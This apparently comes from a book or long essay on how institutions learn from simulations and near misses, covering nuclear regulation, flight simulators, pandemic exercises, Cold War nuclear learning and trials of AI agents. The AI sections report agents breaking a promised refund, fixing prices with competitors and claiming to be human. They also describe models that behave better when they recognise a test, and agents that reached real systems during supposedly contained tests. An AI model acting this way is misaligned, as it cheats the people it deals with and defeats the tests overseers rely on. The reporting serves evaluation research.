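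Critics reply that the regulator had come to depend on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, published around 1996 by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had still not made, at 62 or more plants, and another 389 that operators claimed to have made but the NRC had not checked. It also cited a GAO finding that operators, not the NRC, had first identified all 16 significant events of 1993. That could mean either that operators were good at finding problems or that inspectors were bad at it. The backlog is stronger evidence for the critics, because operators had been under peer pressure for more than 15 years by then. Cooper lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the flaws that reviews found after both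 Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

Devanney makes the opposite complaint, that the institute is too strict. He argues that it is a monopoly controlled by the large utilities and has no reason to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. He would have competing inspection companies report to the insurers. Insurers would have a reason to consider both costs and risks, but plants might choose the most lenient inspector their insurer would accept.

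In 2010 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling, as some people now do for AI developers. Nuclear executives told the commission that self-regulation had transformed their industry's safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, wanted the new body to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The commission also wanted it to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the oil companies, but in 2011 the industry set up a safety centre inside that organisation.

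## Simulations and exercises, from cockpits to AI agents

A peer reviewer who spends two weeks at a nuclear plant will probably not see an emergency, but a simulator can produce one on demand, and nobody gets hurt if the crew handles it badly. The operators at Three Mile Island had trained on the manufacturer's simulator, but President Carter's commission found that it could not reproduce the misleading gauge reading they faced in 1979.

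People use simulation for three purposes. Crews practise emergencies that somebody already understands. Planners act out an event that has not happened, hoping to find weaknesses they did not know about. Organisers stage exercises to persuade people who control money or policy that a danger is real, as some designers of nuclear war games have done. An exercise can succeed at one of these purposes and fail at another.

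### Practising a known emergency

Training *transfers* if practice in a simulator improves performance in the aircraft. Researchers measure this by training two groups of pilots to the same standard, one of them partly in a simulator, and comparing the flying hours each group needs. The *transfer effectiveness ratio* is

$$\frac{A_0 - A_S}{S},$$

where $A_0$ is the number of hours in the air for the group without a simulator and $A_S$ the number for the group that spent $S$ hours in one. A ratio of 1 means that an hour in the simulator replaces an hour of flying.

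Povenmire and Roscoe published an experiment of this kind in 1973, using student pilots and a simple ground trainer. Three hours in the trainer saved about five hours of flying, or about 1.7 for each trainer hour. Eleven hours saved about seven and a half, or about 0.7 for each trainer hour, so the later hours saved much less flying time per hour than the first few. In *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (1992), Hays, Jacobs and colleagues combined 26 experiments, mostly on military pilots. For jets, more than 90% of the comparisons favoured combined simulator and aircraft training over aircraft training alone.

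These experiments cover tasks that trainees perform often, such as landing. Researchers can't run the same experiments on real engine fires, so the evidence on emergencies comes from simulators. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots did well when the events were presented as they had been in training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when surprised. An airline that always announces the engine failure may be teaching its pilots to pass the simulator check without preparing them for an unexpected failure.

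Simulator training can also teach pilots the wrong lesson. In November 2001, the first officer of American Airlines flight 587 pushed hard on alternate rudder pedals after his plane flew into another jet's wake. The tail fin broke off and 265 people died. The NTSB listed the airline's training among the contributing factors. In one exercise, a simulated wake rolled the plane steeply while the simulator briefly blocked the pilot's controls. The exercise may have led pilots to expect a far more violent upset than a real wake would cause.

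Engineers and airlines can find and correct such errors because simulators are compared with data from test flights, and airlines operate thousands of real flights a day. People planning for a severe pandemic have no comparable check.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

In October 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing its response to a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report. They worked from their usual offices by telephone and email, while ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, when a vaccine was on order but had not arrived. In the scenario, up to half the population would fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die.

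The report concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 lessons. Nobody had an overview of the plans, and some of them named organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu, but those staff were leaving.

The most useful discoveries concerned plans that each looked reasonable but might not work together. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could look after them. In March 2020 English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many without a Covid test, although people still dispute how many outbreaks this caused.

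The choice of scenario limited what Cygnus could find. The exercise began in week seven of an influenza pandemic, so players had no reason to ask how they might have stopped it at the start. The government later told Parliament that it had not designed Cygnus to consider other diseases or ways of preventing widespread transmission, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

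A smaller exercise had come closer in February 2016, when health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. In the scenario for Exercise Alice, three patients became 50, with 650 possible contacts. The players discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak the year before, and whether Britain could use hotels for isolation. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, points out that nobody considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

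### What Britain did about it

A committee of ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017 and set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to deal with the lessons by early 2018. The committee, which never met again, had also asked for work on more radical ways to slow a virus and on whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, but the board's work plan left both out.

The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Four months later the government told Parliament that it had acted on all 22. Both statements can be true, because starting work on a lesson counts as acting on it. One lesson did lead to a draft pandemic bill, which helped the government prepare emergency legislation quickly in 2020.

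Former ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal planning had also helped, by bringing in about 15,000 extra staff and improving the government's knowledge of medical supply chains. Hallett replied that the board was already going to miss its deadline. She found that officials regularly stopped preparing for one emergency to work on another.

Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, but the Department of Health did not assign them to anyone. The actions it never completed included a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. Hallett found that British exercises between 2003 and 2016 had repeatedly raised the same problems, including testing, contact tracing and hospital capacity. Sometimes officials responded to a lesson from one exercise by holding another. After Cygnus left out family doctors and other primary care, officials rehearsed that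 part of the response in Exercise Pica in September 2018 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

South Korea, which had suffered a real MERS outbreak, built isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could expand testing fast. It detected Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and isolated people quickly. British officials had also studied MERS and asked some of the right questions, but they had not had to explain any deaths, which may have made preparation seem less urgent. Two countries are a small sample, however, and they differ in many other ways.

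### Crimson Contagion

The United States held a similar exercise just before the pandemic. The City of Chicago (2019) lists four stages, beginning with a discussion among federal health staff in January 2019 and ending with the main exercise on August 13–16. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza virus out of China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. In the simulation, 110 million people fell ill, 7.7 million were hospitalized and 586,000 died.

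The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) organised the exercise. Its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) found that the federal government lacked the money to respond to such a pandemic and that participants did not know which agency was responsible for what. HHS had trouble giving hospitals accurate information, and American manufacturers could not produce enough masks and other protective equipment. The following spring, states bid against one another for masks.

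HHS marked the October draft for official use only. HHS's final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. The public learned of the exercise in March, when the New York Times obtained the draft. According to HuffPost's summary of the Times report, the administration had done little about many of the lessons.

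This criticism is partly unfair to the officials of 2019, because five months was too short a time to build mask factories. The lack of preparation in earlier years is harder to excuse. A majority report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that experts had warned for decades that planning was deficient. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) compared the findings of earlier exercises with the response to Covid-19 and similarly found room for better preparation. Crimson Contagion mostly rediscovered weaknesses that specialists already knew about, and the remaining task was to convince someone who could pay to fix them.

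### Why the exercises did not persuade

In Britain, few people outside government could use Cygnus to press for change. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home companies did not see the results. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not get the Cygnus report until 2020, after another body went to court, and did not hear about Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that councils would have planned differently if they had known that quarantine might matter.

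An exercise can even reassure people it should worry. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he took comfort from learning that a board existed to carry out the lessons of Cygnus. The exercise had revealed a serious danger, but its existence suggested to him that somebody was dealing with it, which is much the same conclusion that people often draw from near misses.

Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging its design. She also recommends that governments publish a report on each civil emergency exercise within three months and, within six months, a plan that names who will do what. Publication would address the secrecy, and the deadlines would give journalists and opposition politicians a date on which to ask what has happened.

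Exercise Pegasus is an early test of these rules. Its three core days were in September and October 2025, and its scenario was a new virus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer and that the government would report the findings in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is more than a year after the last core day. The government can answer that the exercise did not end until the recovery phase, and its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 plan, already draws on early findings. But care homes and councils would wait through another winter for the full results.

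### Letting an AI run a shop

AI developers have an advantage over pandemic planners because they can test the same software that will later do the work and repeat a trial as often as they can afford. Some trials use simulated customers and money. Others are real but small, like the shop that the AI company Anthropic opened in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents.

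In this trial, called Project Vend, a version of Anthropic's model Claude chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote in its own *Project Vend* that it would not hire the model, which it called Claudius.

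Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, instead of promising customers whatever sounded good.

Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the business more than discounts did. Anthropic attributes this to the manager and the shopkeeper being the same underlying model, with many of the same blind spots. This is the same common-cause failure as in the power company example, where the reviewer was a copy of the agent,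 but here it occurred in practice, with small losses at a snack shop.

Both agents also believed things too easily. They were about to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for delivery months later when an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone claimed that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion, the shopkeeper believed it without evidence and declared the colleague chief executive.

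These mistakes did little harm because the shop was only a small fridge. An agent that accepts a false claim about a vote might also accept a false claim about who authorised a payment, so a low-stakes trial can expose a fault that would do more harm elsewhere. But the trial is weak evidence about faults that appear only when an agent controls something important. The customers were also mostly Anthropic employees, who eventually grew bored with tricking the agent. The company then handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who found new ways to get things free.

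Andon Labs also runs a fully simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model, partly by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it, and by agreeing on prices with competitors. The model also sometimes referred to its situation as a simulation, and the profits don't show whether it would have behaved better with real customers.

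### Agents that trade with one another

A shop with one agent cannot show what happens when agents deal with each other. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. In the larger version, 100 AI assistants tried to buy meals or building work for imaginary customers from 300 businesses, each represented by its own agent. An assistant searched a directory, asked businesses about their prices and services, and paid for one of the offers it received.

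They scored each purchase by the customer's utility,

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is what the customer would gain from a suitable purchase, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set $V$ at twice the average price. A customer who wants a $10 meal with outdoor seating gains $11 if the assistant finds one for $9, but loses $8 on an $8 meal indoors.

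When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the strongest assistants came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. They did worse with a more realistic search. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced customers' total utility, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that limited its reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer.

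This is a good example of finding an unknown weakness. No single purchase looks like a failure, since the customer gets a meal. Only someone who can see all 300 menus knows how much better the assistants could have done, and a real market has no such observer. Once found, the bias is easy to reduce, for instance by making the assistant wait for several offers.

The size of these effects is not a reliable forecast, because the customers and menus were synthetic, the agents were basic, and developers have since released stronger models. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own design caused some of the harm from extra choice.

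In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes how the agents interviewed the employees, posted advertisements, haggled and made 186 deals for things such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, after which the employees exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, some employees were given a weaker model and got worse deals, but they did not seem to notice. People cannot learn from such failures if they cannot tell that their agent is doing badly.

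### Rehearsing AI incidents

Governments have begun to hold exercises about AI itself. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 specialists from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour rehearsal of a security incident involving AI. It held a larger one in San Francisco that September. Its playbook, based on both exercises and published in January 2025, explains what companies can tell the agency about such an incident and what the agency will do with the information.

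CISA turned its exercises into public guidance within months, much faster than Britain did with Cygnus, though a document is the easiest result to produce. The exercises mainly treated AI incidents as a kind of cyberattack, in which an outsider has broken into or misused a system. If an organisation's own AI agent causes an incident, staff who have practised for an intruder may lose time looking for one.

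RAND, an American research institute, has rehearsed that case in a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played senior US security officials during a wave of cyberattacks that turned out to be the work of AI agents. Much depended on whom they held responsible, but they could not quickly establish who was behind the attacks.

Other games, such as *Intelligence Rising*, aim to persuade. Its players lead rival governments and AI companies through several imaginary years of progress. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, who reviewed 43 of these games in 2024, thought it gave participants a better sense of how racing makes cooperation harder. Nobody has shown that participants made different decisions afterwards. The organisers also decide how the imaginary technology behaves, so a player who meets an uncontrollable AI has learned what the organisers expect. That player could come away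 with an exaggerated fear, just as the pilots at American Airlines learned to expect a violent wake.

### When the system recognises the test

Unlike a virus or a wing, an AI model might behave differently during an exercise if it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

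In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published evidence that a model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. They had trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about a set of rules against *covert actions*, such as secretly withholding information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But statements that it was probably in a test also became more common in the model's written reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to make the model more aware of the test, and more common when they made it less aware. So part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

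Other measurements from that month vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 58% of Apollo's scenarios, compared with 22% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's own automated tests, the figure for Sonnet 4.5 was about 13%. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, and a scenario that tempts a model to deceive somebody is more likely to look staged. These figures count only what a model writes down, so they miss any test it recognises without saying so. They also don't show whether a model that mentioned the possibility of a test acted on it.

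The rule of three shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 tests. If it treated every test as real, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour would be $3/300$, or 1%. Now suppose it recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others carry information, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{300\,(1-r)}.$$

With $r = 0.58$ it is about 2.4%, and with $r = 0.95$ it is 20%. If the model recognises every test, the clean record rules out nothing. These figures are the worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. The tester does not know $r$, and running more tests of the same kind does not reveal it.

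This became a practical obstacle in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in its early testing that it declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without considerably more work.

### More realistic tests and a look inside the model

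One response is to make the tests harder to recognise. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations, removing personal details and having a new model answer them again before its release. Because the requests are ordinary, they give little sign of being a test. The researchers found that this could reveal misbehaviour that their invented scenarios had missed. However, this method works best for tasks that people already give to AI. There are no records yet of an agent running a national grid on its own, for example, so a tester would have to invent scenarios.

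Developers could also make test results harder to interpret by training models on scenarios that resemble the tests. Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that this had probably happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model trained this way may learn to behave well in general, or it may learn what tests look like, and its scores would improve in either case.

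Another reply is to study what happens inside the model. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and researchers can look in them for a pattern that distinguishes tests from real use. They can then subtract that pattern while the model runs, a technique called *steering*, and see whether the model behaves differently.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add a harmless kind of annotation to its code when it detected a test and to leave it out in real use, so they knew how the model would behave in both situations. Steering made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

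Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed the patterns associated with tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, although Anthropic reported that it still did about as well as earlier models or better. This is better evidence than a clean record alone, but it assumes that the researchers found the right pattern and removed enough of it. Hua and colleagues could check this because they had built the difference in behaviour themselves, whereas nobody knows in advance how a commercial model behaves when unobserved.

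Testers can also let an agent do real work with small stakes, as Anthropic did with its shop. The agent is then right to think the situation is real. But an agent in a realistic setting can do harm if it has access to more than the testers intended. In 2026, several agents reached real systems during tests that their developers had meant to be contained.

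## How nuclear-armed states learned without a nuclear war

A government can't fight a small nuclear war to test its plans, the way testers can give an AI agent a small snack shop to run. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a dispute over war plans in the early 1960s, Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The political scientist Joseph Nye (2011) uses this remark in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* to show how little evidence nuclear strategists had.

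American and Soviet leaders changed how they thought about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Scholars call this *nuclear learning*, though they disagree about how much of the change was learning and whether it helped prevent a war.

### Nye's account

*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) gives the standard account of how these states learned. In *simple learning*, a government finds better means to an aim it already has. In *complex learning*, it notices that its aims conflict and changes its priorities. It is simple learning if an air force discovers that a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground and scatters them over more airfields. The government might then realise that an enemy who fears losing his own bombers could strike first in a crisis. If it decides that it is safer when the enemy's bombers can survive too, its priorities have changed,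 which is complex learning.

Nye looked for learning in five areas and found different amounts in each. His 2011 article describes American and Soviet beliefs converging in four of them:

- **Destructive power:** a nuclear war would be too destructive to fight.
- **Control:** false alarms and accidents could lead to escalation.
- **Proliferation:** nuclear technology exported for peaceful purposes might not stay peaceful.
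- **The arms race:** it was volatile, expensive and risky.

The fifth area, the structure of each side's deterrent forces, is missing from the later list. Both countries kept building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles, which gave each a reason to fear a first strike.

The two sides did most of this learning separately, and more than two decades passed before it led to formal cooperation. Khrushchev recalled that he could not sleep for several days after he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. Sometimes one side copied the other. The US Air Force, for example, decided it could safely keep rail-mobile missiles in garrison after it saw the Soviets doing so.

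Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, adds a distinction between *factual learning*, about what the weapons do, and *inferential learning*, about what policy should follow. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, had argued that the bomb's power is so obvious that any leader who has one becomes cautious. Knopf replies that no leader is born with this knowledge, and that leaders who agree on the facts may disagree on policy. One may want to abolish the weapons while another wants more than the enemy has.

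### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the hydrogen bomb

Before August 1945, many American planners thought of the atomic bomb as an unusually large bomb. General George Marshall considered using several to support an invasion of Japan, with American troops landing soon afterwards, because few people understood what radiation would do to the soldiers.

On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. This is good evidence that the bombing changed Truman's mind, since Wallace recorded his reason at the time. But Japan had offered to surrender that day, which gave Truman another reason to stop.

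The lesson did not pass automatically from Truman to Eisenhower, who said publicly in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. The strategist Bernard Brodie had written in 1946 that nuclear weapons meant the end of strategy, yet Nichols (2011) describes the United States starting another attempt at a nuclear strategy 35 years later.

Weapons tests gave nuclear-armed states some of the experience they lacked. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with about two and a half times the expected force, and fallout sickened the crew of a distant Japanese fishing boat. Churchill said in 1955 that the atomic bomb had stayed within the scope of human control, but that the hydrogen bomb had revolutionised "the entire foundation of human affairs".

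The soldiers who would have fought the war did not necessarily agree. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, told a civilian official that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes he would destroy them on the ground. The official objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay answered that it was his own policy. In 1960 his old command produced a plan for a single strike of 2,164 megatons, whose targets included China because it belonged to the "Sino-Soviet Bloc". Some scholars conclude from such cases that the "nuclear revolution" was always a myth. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) reports their view that academics were recommending how leaders should think rather than describing how they actually thought.

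### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. After 13 days Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Khrushchev had been making threats over Berlin since 1958 and seems to have expected the Americans to accept the missiles once they were in place. Within a year of the crisis, Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University, and the two governments set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Nye thinks both leaders drew lessons about cooperation from coming so close to war.

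The timing fits, but the crisis was not the only cause. Talks on a test ban had begun under Eisenhower, and Knopf found that protests against fallout had already pushed the subject to the top of the agenda. Weil's undergraduate thesis, *Back from the Brink* (2011), lists rival explanations for Khrushchev's change of course, including the balance of nuclear forces, his quarrel with China and domestic politics.

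Soviet officials also drew a less peaceful lesson. A senior diplomat told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to them again, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States.

### Three agreements that fixed known faults

The evidence for learning is best where governments corrected a particular fault.

| Agreement | Earlier trouble | Main provisions |
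|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate | A direct teletype link between the capitals |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | False alarms, and crashes of American bombers carrying nuclear weapons in Spain (1966) and Greenland (1968) | Immediate notice of an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, or of unidentified objects on warning systems; advance notice of some missile launches |
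| Incidents at sea, May 1972 | Harassment between ships and aircraft, including two collisions in two days in 1967 | Ships keep clear of each other's formations and do not aim weapons in mock attacks; the navies meet every year |

People had proposed a hotline before 1962, but the Cuban missile crisis gave the American and Soviet governments an obvious reason to build one. They first used it in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. For example, the Americans used it to explain why their planes were flying towards a US Navy ship that had come under attack.

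The agreement on incidents at sea came closest to ordinary learning from near misses. Encounters were frequent, nearly everyone survived them, and the officers involved could discuss them once a year. But the agreement did not cover every dispute. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about where foreign ships could sail.

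### What war games revealed

In the 1950s, RAND developed political-military war games, which let officials act out a crisis without fighting a war. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that many of the analysts there had fled the Second World War or lived through its horrors. Any reluctance they showed in a game may therefore have come from their wartime experience.

The best-known nuclear war game is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983. Some American planners believed that a few nuclear strikes could show resolve and persuade the Soviets to stop a war in Europe. In the game, the Soviet team answered limited strikes with much larger ones, and the first exchanges killed about half a billion people. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part, later wrote that the game led officials to drop several ideas about early and limited use of nuclear weapons.

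This is weak evidence, since it depends mostly on a participant's account published almost 30 years later. President Reagan had said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", so the game was not the source of that sentence, which he and Gorbachev repeated in a joint statement in 1985. Knopf attributes part of the administration's change to the nuclear freeze movement, whose protests made the administration enter arms talks earlier than it had planned.

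Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records of 26 war games played by senior American officials and other experts during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. They feared retaliation, but also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better. History since Truman already shows that American leaders do not use nuclear weapons, as Ludvik (2019) observes in *Article Review 120*, so the games are more useful for showing why the players held back. The games do not show that playing made anyone more cautious. The players also knew that nobody would die, so leaders in a real crisis might have been more careful than they were, or less careful because they were more frightened.

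Proud Prophet seems to point the other way, possibly because its players worked from existing war plans, which left them less room to refuse.

The public may be less reluctant than the officials. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) discusses a survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. Most respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. If restraint depends on a few officials, their successors will have to learn it again.

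### Nuclear winter

Until the early 1980s, governments estimated the harm from nuclear war mainly by counting deaths from blast, heat and fallout. In a 1975 report, the National Academy of Sciences had expected only modest effects on climate. In December 1983 Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the smoke from burning cities and calculated that it could block enough sunlight to bring temperatures in the middle of continents far below freezing, even in summer. A country could therefore starve even if it won a nuclear war without being bombed.

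The physics was uncertain. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model with a more realistic atmosphere and found much milder cooling. More recent models again predict severe famine, while researchers at Los Alamos have argued that less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. So governments had to act on a simulation that nobody could check against a real case.

Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him. This is direct testimony, but he gave it long afterwards, and a failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster also pushed him towards disarmament. The US Defense Department also accepted, in 1985, that nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that this strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence.

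### Changed beliefs or changed interests

Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, treats learning as a change in beliefs that comes from interpreting experience. A change of policy is not enough to show learning, because a government may act differently when its circumstances change or when people who already held different views take over.

Leaders may also choose a lesson to suit what they already want to do. Levy notes that Truman in Korea, Eden at Suez, Kennedy over Cuba, Johnson in Vietnam and George H. W. Bush in the Persian Gulf all invoked the failure to stand up to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Kennedy had also been reading about how governments blundered into the First World War, which suggested more caution. He could cite history for either firmness or caution, so we cannot tell from his words alone which experience guided him.

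The first treaties limiting long-range missiles, signed in 1972, show how hard it is to tell whether leaders learned from the Cuban missile crisis. By then each side had enough missiles to bargain with and wanted to save money, so leaders might have signed the treaties even if they had learned nothing from the crisis.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would compare people in the same position who had different experiences and check whether their beliefs diverged. Such comparisons are hard to find because the leaders of each country went through the same crises together. The task is also harder because, according to Tetlock, scholars of foreign policy use "learning" in five ways, some of them incompatible.

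The phrase "Soviet learning" also hides disagreement among the people who supposedly learned. In 1965 a Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could still serve political ends. A lieutenant colonel warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

*The Nuclear Seduction* argues that after 1962 leaders still knowingly risked nuclear war in conflicts in the developing world. In October 1973, for example, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert to keep Soviet troops out of the Middle East.

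States that built the bomb later could study all of this in public records, as Michael Krepon points out in the Stimson Center's *Michael Krepon’s Op-ed in Arms Control Wonk on Nuclear Learning*. India and Pakistan still had a crisis of their own, despite the record of the Cuban one. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and within a year Pakistani soldiers had seized mountain posts near Kargil in Indian-held Kashmir, starting a war that lasted about two months. In 2007 the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear accidents, a safeguard they copied from the superpowers.

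### How the military handled its accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan asked whether the American military learned from its own nuclear accidents. The military had plenty of money, strict discipline and a strong motive to avoid an accidental war, all of which should have helped it learn. He found many close calls that outsiders had not known about, and that the military had learned poorly from them.

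On October 28, 1962, the last day of the Cuban crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, but nothing exploded. Practice for such an attack had helped cause the false alarm. Someone was running a test tape that simulated one when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the operators mistook the satellite for a missile.

The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 had been patrolling near the early warning radar at Thule. The patrol was meant to prevent false warnings, because the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed the radar. But if the plane had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders might have seen exactly what they expected from a Soviet attack, so the patrol could itself have caused a false warning.

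Sagan argued that military organisations had reasons to explain such events away. A commander could protect the unit by blaming one operator or by presenting the outcome as proof that the safeguards had worked. Secrecy kept other units from learning what had happened.

On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live U.S. warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Interceptor planes took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. After the story reached the press, Brezhnev wrote to President Carter in alarm. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, told colleagues that such alerts were not rare and added, "There is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me." In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings.

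The military built a separate site for testing its warning software after the 1979 alarm, and it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after the crash in Greenland. Congress and the press had heard about both events. Accidents that stayed secret created much less pressure to change.

### Luck and control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks governments mistake luck for control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he describes three failures to learn from nuclear crises, all of which leave people overconfident that they could manage the next one. He finds this overconfidence in several nuclear-armed states and considers it particularly acute in France. He also worries that the last senior officials who remembered the Cuban missile crisis have died.

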